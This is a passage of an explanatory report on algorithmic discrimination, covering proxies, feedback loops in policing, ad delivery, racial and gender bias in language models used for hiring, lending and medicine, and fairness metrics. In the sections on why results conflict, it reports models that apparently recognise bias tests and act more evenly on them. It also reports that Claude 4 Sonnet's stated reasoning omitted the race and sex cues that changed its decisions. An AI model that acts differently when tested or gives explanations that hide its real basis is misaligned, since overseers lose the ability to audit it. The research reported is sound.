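Another common check is to add race or sex to the model and see whether it makes a statistically significant difference. If it doesn't, the developer may conclude that the model does not depend on race or sex. *The Pursuit of Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), a study of a model used in child welfare, rejects this reasoning. The check shows only that the characteristic adds nothing once the model has the other features. With the 25 weak clues described earlier, adding group membership might make almost no difference, because the clues together already contain nearly all of that information. It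 is more revealing to see how much the weights on the other features change, as when the weight on postcode fell from 0.24 to zero.

Computer scientists have also developed ways to check a model's internal workings for proxies. *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (2017) defines proxy use formally and provides algorithms that find and remove proxies in a trained model. Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson, in *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models*, adapted the idea to formulas that add up weighted features. They look for a part of the formula that correlates closely with the protected characteristic and influences the score. That part can combine several features, so the search can find proxies that checking one feature at a time would miss.

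*Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) applies a similar approach to more complex models. It calculates how much each feature contributed to each person's score and checks whether these contributions, taken together, differ between groups. A difference does not prove proxy discrimination in Prince and Schwarcz's sense, because references would also produce one.

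None of these tests settles how strong a proxy must be before the law should forbid it. *Proxy Discrimination After Students For Fair Admissions* suggests that lawmakers could develop caps on "proxy power" as courts and developers learn more. All the tests require data on the protected characteristic for at least a sample of people, so an organisation that never collects such data cannot find out whether a model that excludes the characteristic still relies on proxies for it.

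### When leaving the characteristic out harms the protected group

Apart from proxies, removing race or sex causes a problem when a feature means different things in different groups, as the teachers' letters did in the earlier college example. A model that lacks the group must give everyone with that feature the same compromise score. Suppose that 100 men and 100 women have a two-year gap in their employment history. Most of the women were caring for children, and 60 of the 100 are qualified. Many of the men had lost jobs because of poor work, and 30 of the 100 are qualified. A model that ignores sex scores all 200 people at 90 / 200 = 0.45. If the employer requires a score of at least 0.50, it rejects everyone, including the 60 qualified women. A model that used sex would give the women 0.60, and the employer would select them.

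Pope and Sydnor's averaging would not help these women, because the mean of 0.60 and 0.30 is also 0.45. The employer needs to interpret the gap differently for men and women, or find out why each applicant stopped working. Asking is often better, since it would also help a man who had been caring for children.

The problem also arises in criminal justice. Corbett-Davies and colleagues note that women reoffend less often than men with similar criminal records. A risk score that ignores sex therefore overstates the risk that women pose, and judges who rely on it may detain women they would otherwise release.

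### The case for blindness

Removing race or sex from the data does prevent the most direct form of discrimination. The Finnish credit company that awarded points for sex and language could not have done so without that information. The rule is also clear, so developers know in advance what they may not use. An applicant, a judge or a regulator can check a list of inputs more easily than a statistical test.

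Privacy is another reason. People may not want an employer to hold a record of their religion, health or sexual orientation, which somebody could misuse later. Prince and Schwarcz note that limits on collecting genetic information also exist to reassure people that taking a test will not count against them.

Removing race or sex from the data also fits the anticlassification view of discrimination law, since an employer that never records race cannot be accused of adjusting scores because of it. In August, the US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD, 2026) objected that disparate-impact liability pushes organisations into decisions based on race, as the Office of Legal Counsel had in June. HUD also called the usual racial categories arbitrary.

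Whether removing race or sex from the data works depends on what other information the decision-maker has. *On Formalizing Fairness in Prediction with Machine Learning* (2017) cites research in which race-blind policies were less efficient in the long run than race-conscious ones, but also studies in which blind decisions worked for particular tasks. This approach is most likely to work when the remaining information reveals little about the person, as with an anonymous work sample. Large collections of personal data reveal much more, and *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025), a survey of the field, still judges the approach generally insufficient.

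Much of the case for hiding protected characteristics concerns their use in making decisions. An organisation can keep them from the people and models that make decisions, and still let a separate team use them to test the results. This gives up some privacy, but it lets the team detect hidden proxies.

### The proposed housing safe harbour

In August 2019, HUD proposed three defences for landlords, lenders and insurers facing disparate impact claims over a model (HUD, 2019). A defendant could list the model's main inputs and show both that none relied in any material part on "substitutes or close proxies" for protected classes and that the model predicted credit risk or a similar valid objective. It could instead show that a recognised outside firm that set industry standards had produced the model, or that a neutral expert had validated the model and found no close proxies.

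HUD reasoned that models could extend credit to underserved communities, and that a defendant who succeeded would have shown that the model did not cause the disparity. The second argument fails when proxies are spread over many features. Suppose a landlord chose tenants using the five weak clues from the earlier employer example and a threshold of 0.4. The landlord would select the applicants with at least three clues, who make up 84% of group A and 16% of group B. The model would have caused that gap, but checking each input separately might reveal no close proxy. Upturn (2019), a research and advocacy group, made the same general objection, that models without close proxies can still have discriminatory effects.

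HUD's proposal would have let plaintiffs respond by showing that an input correlated with a protected class. But defendants could have raised the defence at the start of a case, before plaintiffs had obtained evidence about the model. HUD also stated that its rules did not require or encourage companies to collect data on race or sex, and that failing to collect it would not count against them. A lender could therefore have denied using proxies without holding the data needed to check. The digital rights group EFF warned that the defences would end even lawsuits over models with blatantly discriminatory results.

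HUD dropped the algorithm defence from its final rule in September 2020. According to Consumer Finance Monitor's *HUD issues final rule revising its Fair Housing Act disparate impact standards* (2020), the department called the defence "unnecessarily broad" and thought it "premature" to address algorithms directly. The ABA Banking Journal reports that HUD replaced it with a defence for practices intended to predict an outcome, if the predicted outcome had no disparate impact. Plaintiffs could overcome that defence by identifying a less discriminatory alternative that achieved the same result without materially greater cost.

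The replacement never took effect either, because a federal court in Massachusetts suspended the 2020 rule before its start date. In 2023 HUD restored its 2013 rule, which has no special defence for models. The January 2026 proposal to delete the disparate-impact regulations (HUD, 2026) would leave the courts to decide under the Fair Housing Act whether a model without obvious proxies can still discriminate, and would not revive the safe harbour.

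## How do optimisation, deployment and feedback add to the disparity?

A model trained on accurate records of a representative sample can still disadvantage a group. *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) names six sources of harm, from data collection to use. Past injustice, poor sampling and poor measurement affect the data. The other three arise later, when a developer fits one formula to groups that differ, when a developer tests the model on people unlike those it will score, or when an organisation uses the scores for something the model was not built to predict. Decisions based on a model can also distort the data used to train the next one.

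### One formula for everyone

Doctors use HbA1c, a blood measurement, to diagnose and monitor diabetes. Suresh and Guttag cite research suggesting that HbA1c levels differ in complex ways between ethnic groups and between men and women. The same reading may therefore mean different things in different groups, as the employment gap in the earlier example may.

Suppose that 30% of group A patients with a certain reading develop complications, compared with 50% of group B patients with that reading. The training data contain 900 such patients from group A and 100 from group B. A model that has only the reading gives them all the average risk:

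0.9 × 30% + 0.1 × 50% = 32%

This score is 2 points too high for group A and 18 points too low for group B. If the clinic offers extra check-ups to patients whose risk is at least 45%, everyone in group B with this reading should be offered them, but nobody is. Every label is correct, and the sample may match the population exactly. Group B fares worse because group A has nine times as many patients and therefore much more influence on the score.

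Collecting more cases from group B would not solve the problem. With 900 patients from each group, the score would change to 40%, which is 10 points wrong for everyone and still too low for anyone in group B to get the check-ups. The clinic needs a formula in which the reading can count differently for each group. Adding group membership as one more term may not be enough, because a simple additive formula would raise every group B patient's score by the same amount, whatever the reading. Suresh and Guttag recommend methods that fit partly separate formulas to different groups.

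A developer can easily miss the misfit by looking only at the average error, which is just 3.6 points for the original 1,000 patients. Benchmarks, the standard test collections for comparing models, can hide errors in the same way. Darker-skinned women appeared in only 4.4% of the images in one face-analysis benchmark, so a product could have misjudged all of them and still scored 95.6%.

### Thresholds, new populations and new uses

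An organisation can widen a gap between groups simply by moving the threshold. Suppose the employer in the hiring example has a model whose scores are correct for both groups and take only three values.

| Score | Group A applicants | Group B applicants |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 400 | 40 |
| 0.5 | 300 | 180 |
| 0.1 | 300 | 780 |

With a threshold of 0.4, the employer selects 70% of group A and 22% of group B, so group B's selection rate is 31% of group A's. With a threshold of 0.75, it selects 40% of group A and 4% of group B, and the ratio falls to 10%. The share of qualified people selected also falls much further in group B (from 61% to 16%) than in group A (from 94% to 64%). An employer might choose 0.75 because it considers hiring an unqualified person three times as harmful as rejecting a qualified one, without considering the effect on group B.

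A model can also become less accurate when it is used in a different place or at a later time. Suresh and Guttag give the example of data from Boston, which may not represent Indianapolis, or even Boston 30 years later. If a clinic uses the diabetes model and 60% of its patients with that HbA1c reading belong to group B, the average error across all its patients with that reading rises from 3.6 to 11.6 points. The developer's hold-out test would not detect this increase, because its cases come from the original population.

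Organisations sometimes use a tool for something other than its intended purpose. Courts have tools that estimate how likely a person is to reoffend, and judges may also use these estimates to help decide the length of a sentence. But an accurate prediction of reoffending may give no information about whether an extra year in prison would prevent it. Suresh and Guttag cite researchers who warn that this use can justify longer imprisonment on the basis of personal characteristics. They also cite a study of Kentucky which found that evaluating such tools in isolation had given a highly unrealistic picture of their benefits and consequences.

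### Patrols and crime records

Police forces use predictive policing software to forecast where crime will occur and decide where to patrol. Officers then record the crimes they discover, and those records go into the next forecast. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) uses a simple model to show how this can go wrong even if officers behave identically everywhere. The model has two areas, A and B, one officer, and an urn of coloured balls that represents the crime records.

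1. The urn starts with red balls for past crimes in area A and black balls for past crimes in area B.
2. Each day, the police draw a ball at random and put it back. The officer patrols area A if it is red and area B if it is black.
3. The officer discovers a crime with a probability equal to the true crime rate in that area.
4. If the officer discovers a crime, the police add another ball of the same colour. The area without a patrol cannot gain a ball that day.

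If the two areas have the same crime rate, the urn's long-run mixture is random rather than half red and half black, and it depends on the balls the urn contained at the start. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every possible split is equally likely, so the police could end up sending nearly all patrols to one area even though both have the same crime rate.

If the rates differ, let n be the number of balls for an area and λ its crime rate. The chance that the next new ball belongs to area B is:

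n_B λ_B / (n_A λ_A + n_B λ_B)

In an example from Ensign and colleagues, the crime rate is 10% in area A and 11% in area B. If patrols were divided in proportion to crime, the officer would go to area B on 52.4% of days. In the urn model, the share of days spent in area B moves towards that figure and then past it.

| Area B's current share of the balls | Chance that the next new ball is for area B |
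|---|---|
| 50% | 52.4% |
| 60% | 62.3% |
| 90% | 90.8% |

The chance in the right-hand column is always higher than area B's current share, so the share tends to keep rising, and in the long run area B gets all the patrols. Because the crime rates are so close, an urn starting with 100 balls of each colour would need trillions of new records before this drift alone brought area B's share to 90%. The process is faster when crime rates differ more or when the software discards old records.

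Kristian Lum and William Isaac had simulated the same effect in 2016 with data from Oakland, California. They ran PredPol, a commercial forecasting program, on the city's past crime records, and used public health data to estimate where people were likely to use drugs. When they fed the crimes discovered by simulated patrols back into PredPol, its predictions moved further from the estimated pattern of drug use, and it repeatedly sent officers to the same neighbourhoods.

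Ensign and colleagues then ran their urn model on the Oakland data, with a 1% chance of each record dropping out after every round. The area with the most records had 609 and an estimated 3.69 incidents of drug use a day, while the area with the second most had 379 records and an estimated 2.82 incidents. In proportion to drug use, the first area should have received 56.7% of the patrols, but the simulation ended up sending all of them there. The same happened when they paired it with an area that had only 7 records but an estimated 2.36 incidents a day. The first area had 87 times as many records as that area, but only about 1.6 times as much drug use. Both studies simulated patrols, so they are evidence of how the software could behave, not of what Oakland's police did.

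Reports from residents reduce the problem, because people can call the police from areas that officers do not patrol. When Ensign and colleagues gave reported and discovered crimes equal weight, their urn model came closer to the correct split but did not reach it.

One correction is to discard more of the discovered crimes from places that officers visit more often. Suppose areas A and B both have a crime rate of 10%, and the police send 900 patrols to A and 100 to B. They discover 90 crimes in A and 10 in B. The correction drops 90% of the records from A and 10% of those from B, which leaves 9 from each. The forecasting program itself doesn't need to change. In simulations of PredPol, the corrected predictions still fluctuated, but around the right split.

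The correction assumes that officers discover crime at its true rate wherever they patrol. If they stop people in area A for conduct they would ignore in area B, the records will exaggerate crime in A even after the software adjusts for the number of patrols. If most residents of area A belong to an ethnic minority, this can lead to discrimination.

### What happened to the people who were rejected?

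Ensign and colleagues model only policing, but they note that hiring, lending and decisions about releasing prisoners raise a similar problem. A lender cannot observe whether a rejected applicant would have repaid, and an employer cannot observe how well a rejected applicant would have worked.

In the earlier example of biased supervisors, a model gave some group B applicants a score of 0.48 when the correct score was 0.80. The employer required 0.5, so it rejected them all. Even if it now appoints fair supervisors, they will have no new workers with that background to assess, so the employer will get no evidence that the score is too low. If the model had instead scored people at 0.80 when only 48% were qualified, the employer would have hired them and soon discovered the error. New data therefore correct undeserved acceptances much more readily than undeserved rejections. In lending, repeated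 rejection can also keep a person's credit file thin, because they cannot build a record of repaying loans.

Ensign and colleagues' correction is related to a standard survey method that gives more weight to people who were less likely to be sampled. Weighting cannot help if people had no chance of being sampled, so the employer would have to hire some applicants whom the model rejects. If it hired 20 of the wrongly scored applicants at random, about 16 would turn out to be qualified, which would be strong evidence against a score of 0.48. About four would be unqualified, and a lender running the same test would have to accept some defaults.

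### Who sees the advertisement?

People can also miss a job because they never see it advertised. When a platform such as Facebook has space for an advertisement, it holds an automatic auction between the advertisers who want to reach that user. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula that determines the winner on Meta's platforms:

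total value = bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score

The estimated action rate is the predicted chance that the user will do what the advertiser wants, such as clicking on the ad. An advertiser can reach fewer women than men because rivals bid more for women's attention or because the platform predicts that women are less likely to act.

In *Algorithmic Bias?*, Lambrecht and Tucker (2018) found evidence of the first cause. They placed a Facebook advertisement for careers in science, technology, engineering and mathematics in 191 countries and asked the platform to show it to both men and women. It reached over 20% more men than women, although women who saw it were more likely to click (0.167% of views, compared with 0.131% for men). Women were also at least as active on the platform, and the gap in reach did not depend on how unequal men and women were in each country.

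The remaining explanation was price, and Lambrecht and Tucker found that women cost more to reach. This was probably because women control much household spending and, in data from one online retailer, were more likely to buy after clicking. Companies selling household goods could therefore outbid a careers website. Women clicked 27% more often than men, but if showing them the advertisement cost more than 27% extra, clicks from men would still have been cheaper. Lambrecht and Tucker tried to run separate campaigns for men and women, but the platform refused because US law forbids aiming a job advertisement at one sex. They doubt that publishing the algorithm would have helped regulators, who would probably have seen only a program that minimised advertisers' costs.

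An advertisement's content, as well as the price of reaching each group, affects who sees it. In *Discrimination through optimization*, Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019) first ran identical Facebook advertisements with daily budgets from $1 to $50. The audience was more than 55% male at very low budgets and less than 45% male at high ones, which fits the price explanation. They then changed only the content, keeping the budget, target audience and timing the same. Advertisements for lumber jobs reached an audience that was over 90% male, those for supermarket cashiers an audience that was 85% female, and those for taxi jobs an audience that was 75% Black. These advertisements all faced the same competition, so rival bids could not explain the differences.

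Ali and colleagues also tested whether the platform was reacting to users' clicks or making its own prediction from the content. They took pictures that would stereotypically interest men or women and made them 98% transparent, so that users saw only a white square. Among US users generally, the advertisements with hidden "male" pictures still reached an audience about 60% male, compared with about 45% for the "female" ones. Users could not have responded to the hidden pictures, so Facebook's software was almost certainly classifying them automatically.

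In 2021, university researchers tested whether differences in qualifications explain why men and women are shown different job advertisements. They compared advertisements for similar jobs at different companies. Reuters (2021) reports that Facebook showed an advertisement for delivery work at Instacart mostly to women and one for delivery work at Domino's mostly to men. According to The Intercept (2021), the audiences matched the existing imbalance between men and women at each company, although the qualifications were the same. Later that year, Global Witness reported that 96% of the people who saw its UK advertisement for mechanics were men. Similar tests led to the Dutch and French decisions against Meta.

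Meta has since introduced a correction for housing, job and credit advertisements in the United States. Imana and colleagues found that it reduces the skew but raises advertisers' costs. Elsewhere, who sees an advertisement can still depend on what the advertiser asks the platform to maximise. *Into the Unknown* (Corpus and Koenecke, 2026) studied a US state agency that used Google Search to advertise support for small businesses and wanted to reach men and women equally. The agency ran two campaigns with the same settings, except that one maximised clicks and the other maximised further activity on the agency's website. Over 31 weeks, men received 55.0% of the views in the first campaign and 48.6% in the second, excluding users whose gender Google had not inferred.

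Men clicked more often in the first campaign, which may explain the difference, but Corpus and Koenecke could not inspect Google's auction to check. The agency later tried campaigns aimed separately at men and women, with equal budgets. Men still received 52.2% of the views when the goal was clicks, because women cost more to reach.

The pattern extends to politics. Bär, Corso and colleagues (2026), in *Gender-based discrepancies in the algorithmic delivery of political ads on social media*, analysed more than 110,000 Facebook and Instagram advertisements from the 2024 European elections, none of them targeted by gender. Men's share of the audience minus women's was 6.2 percentage points higher for populist parties than for others, after accounting for content, timing, age targeting and country, so men's share was about 3 points higher. The study was not an experiment, and some of this difference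 between parties may come from differences between the advertisements that the controls missed. Results also varied widely by country: men's share of the audience for populist advertisements was 21.3 points higher than women's in Germany, but 9.9 points lower in Estonia.

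## Do large language models discriminate when they assess people?

Organisations can now automate decisions without training a scoring model. For example, an employer can give an applicant's CV and a job description to a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, and ask whether to interview the applicant. In tests, these models sometimes treat people differently because of race, sex, age or disability. The differences are usually small when a name is the only clue to someone's race or sex, and they do not always favour the same groups.

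### How they differ from a scoring model

Developers train a language model in two stages. During pre-training, the model learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text, much of it from the web, and picks up associations between groups of people and jobs, crimes or illnesses. Developers call the result a base model. During post-training, they use example answers and people's ratings to train it to follow instructions and avoid openly prejudiced statements.

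The employer therefore writes a prompt, perhaps asking for "strong candidates", rather than choosing a target variable or supplying labels. The model's training largely determines what counts as strong. An investigator has no column of labels to check for past prejudice. The model's answers can also change with the wording of the prompt, so two employers using the same model may disadvantage different people.

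### What a paired test measures

Most studies use a paired test, which economists developed to study human employers. Researchers submit two applications that are identical except for a name or another cue, and compare the decisions. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) created four pairs of candidates for each of 6,006 real job postings, with one distinctively Black name and one distinctively White name in each pair. They asked 14 models to say yes or no to offering each candidate a telephone interview.

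With GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2023, both candidates in most pairs got the same answer. In 953 pairs only the candidate with the White name got a yes, and in 443 only the candidate with the Black name did. The gap in selection rates is:

(953 − 443) / 24,024 = 2.1 percentage points

Since nothing else differed within a pair, the names caused the gap. A paired test can therefore be strong evidence of unequal treatment, especially in Europe, where direct discrimination does not require intent. It is much less informative about disparate impact. The postcode model described earlier would pass such a test, because changing an applicant's name would not change the score, yet it selected 90% of group A and 10% of group B.

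Language models can give different answers to the same prompt. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, cite a study in which one clinical system changed its action in 8.7% of exact repeats of a prompt. So if changing a patient's race alters 9% of answers, that may just be random variation. Researchers therefore need to check whether the changes mostly go against one group.

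### Hiring

Of the 14 models, only GPT-3.5 favoured White names. The 13 later models either showed no clear gap or favoured Black names, by up to 3.0 points. GPT-3.5 also favoured men, by 1.9 points, while ten of the other twelve models tested for a sex gap favoured women, by 0.2 to 5.8 points. Gao and colleagues describe this as a reversal between generations of models, but GPT-3.5 is the study's only model from before 2024. Title VII also protects men and White applicants, so an employer could not defend the newer gaps by pointing out that they favour women and minorities.

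Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, tested 29 models on fictional candidates for 177 occupations. They stated each candidate's race, sex and disability status outright. The table compares the 20 post-trained models with human employers in earlier paired experiments.

| Equally qualified candidates | Selected by language models | Positive responses from human employers |
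|---|---|---|
| Women, compared with men | 13% more often | 4% more often |
| Black, compared with white | 9% more often | 32% less often |
| Disabled, compared with non-disabled | 6% less often | 41% less often |

None of the models' average gaps would trigger the four-fifths rule, and the penalty for disabled candidates is much smaller than the one human employers impose. But a disabled applicant does not need group statistics to bring a claim under US law, and a 6% penalty could affect many people if most employers used these models.

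Post-training produced most of the differences. In ten pairs of base and post-trained models, it increased the advantages of women and Black candidates about fivefold and the disability penalty about two and a half times. Base models also barely responded to qualifications, and post-training multiplied their weight by 3.4 to 4.5, so the disability penalty grew proportionally less than the influence of qualifications.

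Wang and colleagues suggest that disabled people fared worse because developers' training examples cover them less. They examined the safety examples used to train Olmo 3, whose developer publishes its training data. Examples advocating equality for disabled people were 34% rarer than those advocating sex equality and 40% rarer than those advocating racial equality. That fits the explanation, but retraining the model with more examples about disability would be a stronger test.

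Large language models may also disadvantage older applicants. Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, asked ten openly available models to choose between two candidates, using graduation dates to signal whether one of them was under 35 or over 45. Post-training made the models 3.6% less likely to call back older applicants, and eight of the ten moved in that direction. The models were fairly small, so larger commercial ones may behave differently.

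The same study measured how often all the models reject the same person. Suppose ten employers each reject half their applicants. If their decisions are unrelated, all ten will reject about one applicant in a thousand, but if they use the same model in the same way, they will all reject the same half. Bone and colleagues found that post-training raised the share of people rejected by every model from 5.6% to 17.3%. Much of the agreement probably concerned skills and degrees, which employers may legitimately consider. But the share ranged from 12.2% to 21.7% across groups defined by race, sex and age, mainly because of age.

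### Credit and medical advice

In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2025) gave language models real mortgage applications and varied only the borrower's race. Several generations of models recommended more refusals and higher interest rates for Black applicants, especially on riskier loans. According to National Mortgage News' *Telling AI not to be biased surprisingly works*, Black applicants needed credit scores about 120 points higher than white applicants' to get the same approval rate from GPT-4. Telling the model not to be biased reduced the gap considerably.

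Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, found no clear racial gap in five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. They varied the names in hiring, lending and emergency medicine cases, and none of their 36 planned comparisons was statistically significant after they corrected for the number of tests. In yes-or-no hiring decisions, the gap was 0.2 percentage points. But they used only 12 credit files, which may have included few of the risky loans where Bowen and colleagues found the largest disparities.

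In medicine, Young and Matthews tested 17 models on pain treatment in two studies, using 50 cases written by clinicians and six of their own. They varied the patient's race and sex, either stating them or giving only a name. None of the 1,386 comparisons in the larger study was significant after correction for multiple comparisons, though chance alone would have made about 69 look significant at the usual 5% threshold without it. The models' pain ratings differed between groups by less than one point on a ten-point scale. The evidence on opioids is weaker, because the smaller study could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points. The choice of model and settings mattered far more than the patient's identity. Depending on that choice, the same white male patient received the high opioid dose in 6% to 93% of answers.

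Other medical decisions have produced larger gaps. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* describes a study by Omar and colleagues of nine models and 1,000 emergency cases. The models recommended mental health assessments about six to seven times more often for some patients labelled LGBTQIA+, even though the clinical facts were the same. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026) swapped the sex of emergency patients, and five models changed between 9.9% and 43.8% of their urgency ratings. It cautions that these changes show inconsistent answers but are not evidence of harm, because nobody compared the ratings with patients' outcomes.

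### Dialect and other cues

The tests that found little racial bias mostly relied on names or explicit labels, but models respond very differently to dialect. In *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) showed 12 versions of older models, up to GPT-4, short texts in African American English or standard American English. Some of the texts were translations of each other, so only the dialect differed. They asked the models what each writer was like, what job the writer might have and how a court should treat the writer, without mentioning race.

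When asked about African Americans directly, GPT-4 associated them most strongly with words including "intelligent" and "ambitious". It associated writers of African American English most strongly with words including "suspicious", "aggressive" and "ignorant". The models also matched these writers with less prestigious jobs. In hypothetical trials where the text was the only evidence, the models convicted 68.7% of defendants who used African American English and 62.1% of those who used standard English. When defendants were guilty of murder, the models chose the death penalty for 27.7% of those who used African American English and 22.8% of those who used standard English.

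Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3 with its successor GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had trained on human feedback. GPT-3.5's open associations with African Americans were much more favourable, but its associations with African American English had not clearly improved. People who rate answers can easily spot an insult to a racial group but are less likely to notice that a model ranks one dialect below another.

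The dialect penalty has persisted in newer models. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) found that all 19 models it tested rated writers of African American English as less hireable, and the difference was statistically significant for 14. The penalty matters most when a model reads messages or interview transcripts, since many applicants write their CVs in standard English.

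Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, compared ways of signalling a user's race (names, dialect, earlier conversations and explicit labels) in requests for medical, salary and legal advice. The type of cue changed the answers more than the race it signalled. GPT-5.2's legal advice appeared to favour Black users with some cues and white users with others. A test that uses only names therefore cannot show that a model treats Black people fairly in general.

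### Why the results conflict

Studies disagree partly because their prompts differ. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) found almost no racial gap when they used simple hiring prompts that warned against discrimination. When they added a real company's name, location and description of its culture, gaps appeared despite the warning. Mistral Small's gap, for example, rose from 2 points to 11. Across the models, the gaps reached 12 points and always favoured Black and female candidates. Removing language about diversity from the company description made little difference.

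Asking some models to explain their reasoning before deciding removed the gap, but it returned when they were instructed to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The explanations never mentioned race or sex, even for 63 CVs on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the candidate's race or sex changed. An employer could not have detected the discrimination by reading the explanations. The wording of the job advertisement may also matter, as *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) links it to racial and gender bias.

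The type of decision can also affect how models treat different groups. In *FairFund-Bench*, Lukk (2026) asked 14 models to assess appeals for money to cover medical bills, rent or education. The models favoured minority claimants when rating appeals one at a time, but placed some minority groups lower when ranking appeals side by side. When dividing $10,000 between appeals that were identical except for the names, they mostly split it equally, with an average racial gap of $36. The gap rose to $121 when the appeals also differed in other ways. One possible explanation is that the models detect an obvious test of bias and divide the money more evenly.

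Vohra and Ravikiran tried to reproduce the reversal between rating and ranking in hiring, lending and medicine, but did not find it. The models they tested usually recognized the obvious tests as tests of bias, and gave identical applications equal ranks every time. But they also gave equal ranks when the applications differed only in a hobby, so the ties do not show that the models were hiding a racial preference. Being listed first improved a candidate's rank by 0.11 places, at least as much as any racial difference the study measured. An employer could remove that advantage by ranking the list in several shuffled orders and averaging the results.

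The choice of names can reverse a finding. *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2024) tested three models that turn documents into lists of numbers and measure how similar they are. It selected the 10% of CVs most similar to each job description. The models preferred White names in 85.1% of tests when those names were about 5.5 times as common in written text as the Black names, a ratio that roughly matches the US population. When the names were equally common, the models preferred Black names in 51.9% of tests and White names in 22.2%. The models may therefore have been reacting partly to how common a name was. That explanation would not help rejected applicants, because Black names are rarer in the United States.

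### Correcting the model from the inside

Since warnings in the prompt were unreliable, Karvonen and Marks changed how models process race and sex. A language model represents each piece of text internally as a long list of numbers, which mathematicians treat as a point in space. The correction has three steps:

1. Average the points for texts about Black people and for texts about white people. The line between the two averages gives a direction, u, associated with race.
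2. Find the midpoint between the two averages along that direction, b.
3. Whenever the model processes an application, move each point v to the midpoint along u, leaving its position in every other direction unchanged.

In symbols, with ⟨v, u⟩ for the position of v along u, the new point is:

v′ = v − (⟨v, u⟩ − b) u

The researchers did the same for sex. The correction usually reduced the gaps to less than 1 point, and always to less than 2.5 points. It also worked when the only clue to race was membership of a historically Black college's alumni network, which would have remained visible if names were deleted. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by between 0.1 and 3.7 points, depending on the model. The method requires access to the model's internal numbers, so an employer that rents a commercial model cannot apply it without the developer's help. The study covered only Black and white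 candidates and men and women, so it does not show whether the method would help disabled or older applicants.

### Preference for a model's own writing

Many applicants now use language models to write their CVs, which creates a different kind of unequal treatment. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) took 2,245 CVs that people had written before such tools were common and had seven models produce new versions. Most of the models favoured their own version over the human one, even after the researchers controlled for quality. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified applicants who wrote their own CVs. The gap was largest in fields such as sales and accounting.

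This preference is not based on a protected characteristic, but it could put older or disabled applicants at a disadvantage if they were less likely to use the employer's model to write their CVs. A test that changed only names would miss this. Xu and colleagues reduced the preference for a model's own text over human writing by 17% to 63%, either by telling the model to ignore who wrote the CV or by combining its vote with those of smaller models that were worse at recognising their own writing.

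## How is unfairness measured, and why do the measures conflict?

Most of the studies of language models compared how often a model selected people from each group. This is one of several measures of unfairness, and a model can do well on one and badly on another. For example, the hypothetical hiring model selected 500 of the 1,000 applicants in group A and 200 of the 1,000 in group B. Of those selected, 400 in group A and 160 in group B were qualified. In the table, TP and FP stand for true and false positives, and TN and FN for true and false negatives.

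| Measure | Calculation | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | (TP + FP) / all applicants | 50% | 20% |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 80% | 80% |
| True positive rate | TP / (TP + FN) | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | 20% | 5% |

Computer scientists call equal selection rates "statistical parity" and equal precision "predictive parity". They call equal true positive rates "equal opportunity", and equal true and false positive rates "equalised odds". The hiring model therefore satisfies predictive parity and equal opportunity, but violates statistical parity and equalised odds.

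Different people care about different rates. The employer cares most about precision, because it has to work with the people it selects. A qualified applicant cares about the true positive rate, which is their chance of being selected and is 80% in both groups. An unqualified applicant's chance of being selected is 20% in group A but only 5% in group B.

### Selection rates and chance

Group B's selection rate is 0.4 times group A's. To reach the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8, the employer would have to select 400 people from group B instead of 200. Chien and colleagues note that the EEOC itself calls the rule "merely a rule of thumb", and that machine-learning researchers have given it far more weight than it has in law.

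The rule compares only the rates of favourable decisions, so it can miss large differences in refusal rates. If a lender approves 98% of one group and 90% of another, the ratio is 0.92 and the lender passes, even though the second group's refusal rate is 10%, five times the first group's 2%.

The rule also takes no account of the number of applicants. Selecting five out of ten people from group A and two out of ten from group B gives the same ratio of 0.4, but a gap that size could easily be chance. A common significance test divides the gap by the amount that chance alone would typically produce:

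z = (r_A − r_B) / √( r(1 − r)(1/n_A + 1/n_B) )

Here r_A and r_B are the two groups' selection rates, r is the rate for everyone together, and n_A and n_B are the numbers of applicants. z is about 14 with 1,000 applicants in each group, but only about 1.4 with ten in each. Statisticians usually call a gap significant if z is above roughly 2, because chance alone would produce a gap that large only about 5% of the time. The US Supreme Court used a similar threshold, "two or three standard deviations", in *Hazelwood School District v. United States* (1977).

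A very large sample creates the opposite problem. With 100,000 applicants in each group, selection rates of 50% and 49% give a z of 4.5, although the ratio is 0.98. The test shows that the gap is probably real, but not that one percentage point matters. The Uniform Guidelines allow for both problems. A gap too small to violate the four-fifths rule may still count as adverse impact if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger gap may not count if the numbers are small. UK courts, by contrast, often resist fixed thresholds to avoid relying too heavily on data, according to *Formalising Anti-Discrimination Law in Automated Decision Systems*.

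### Calibration

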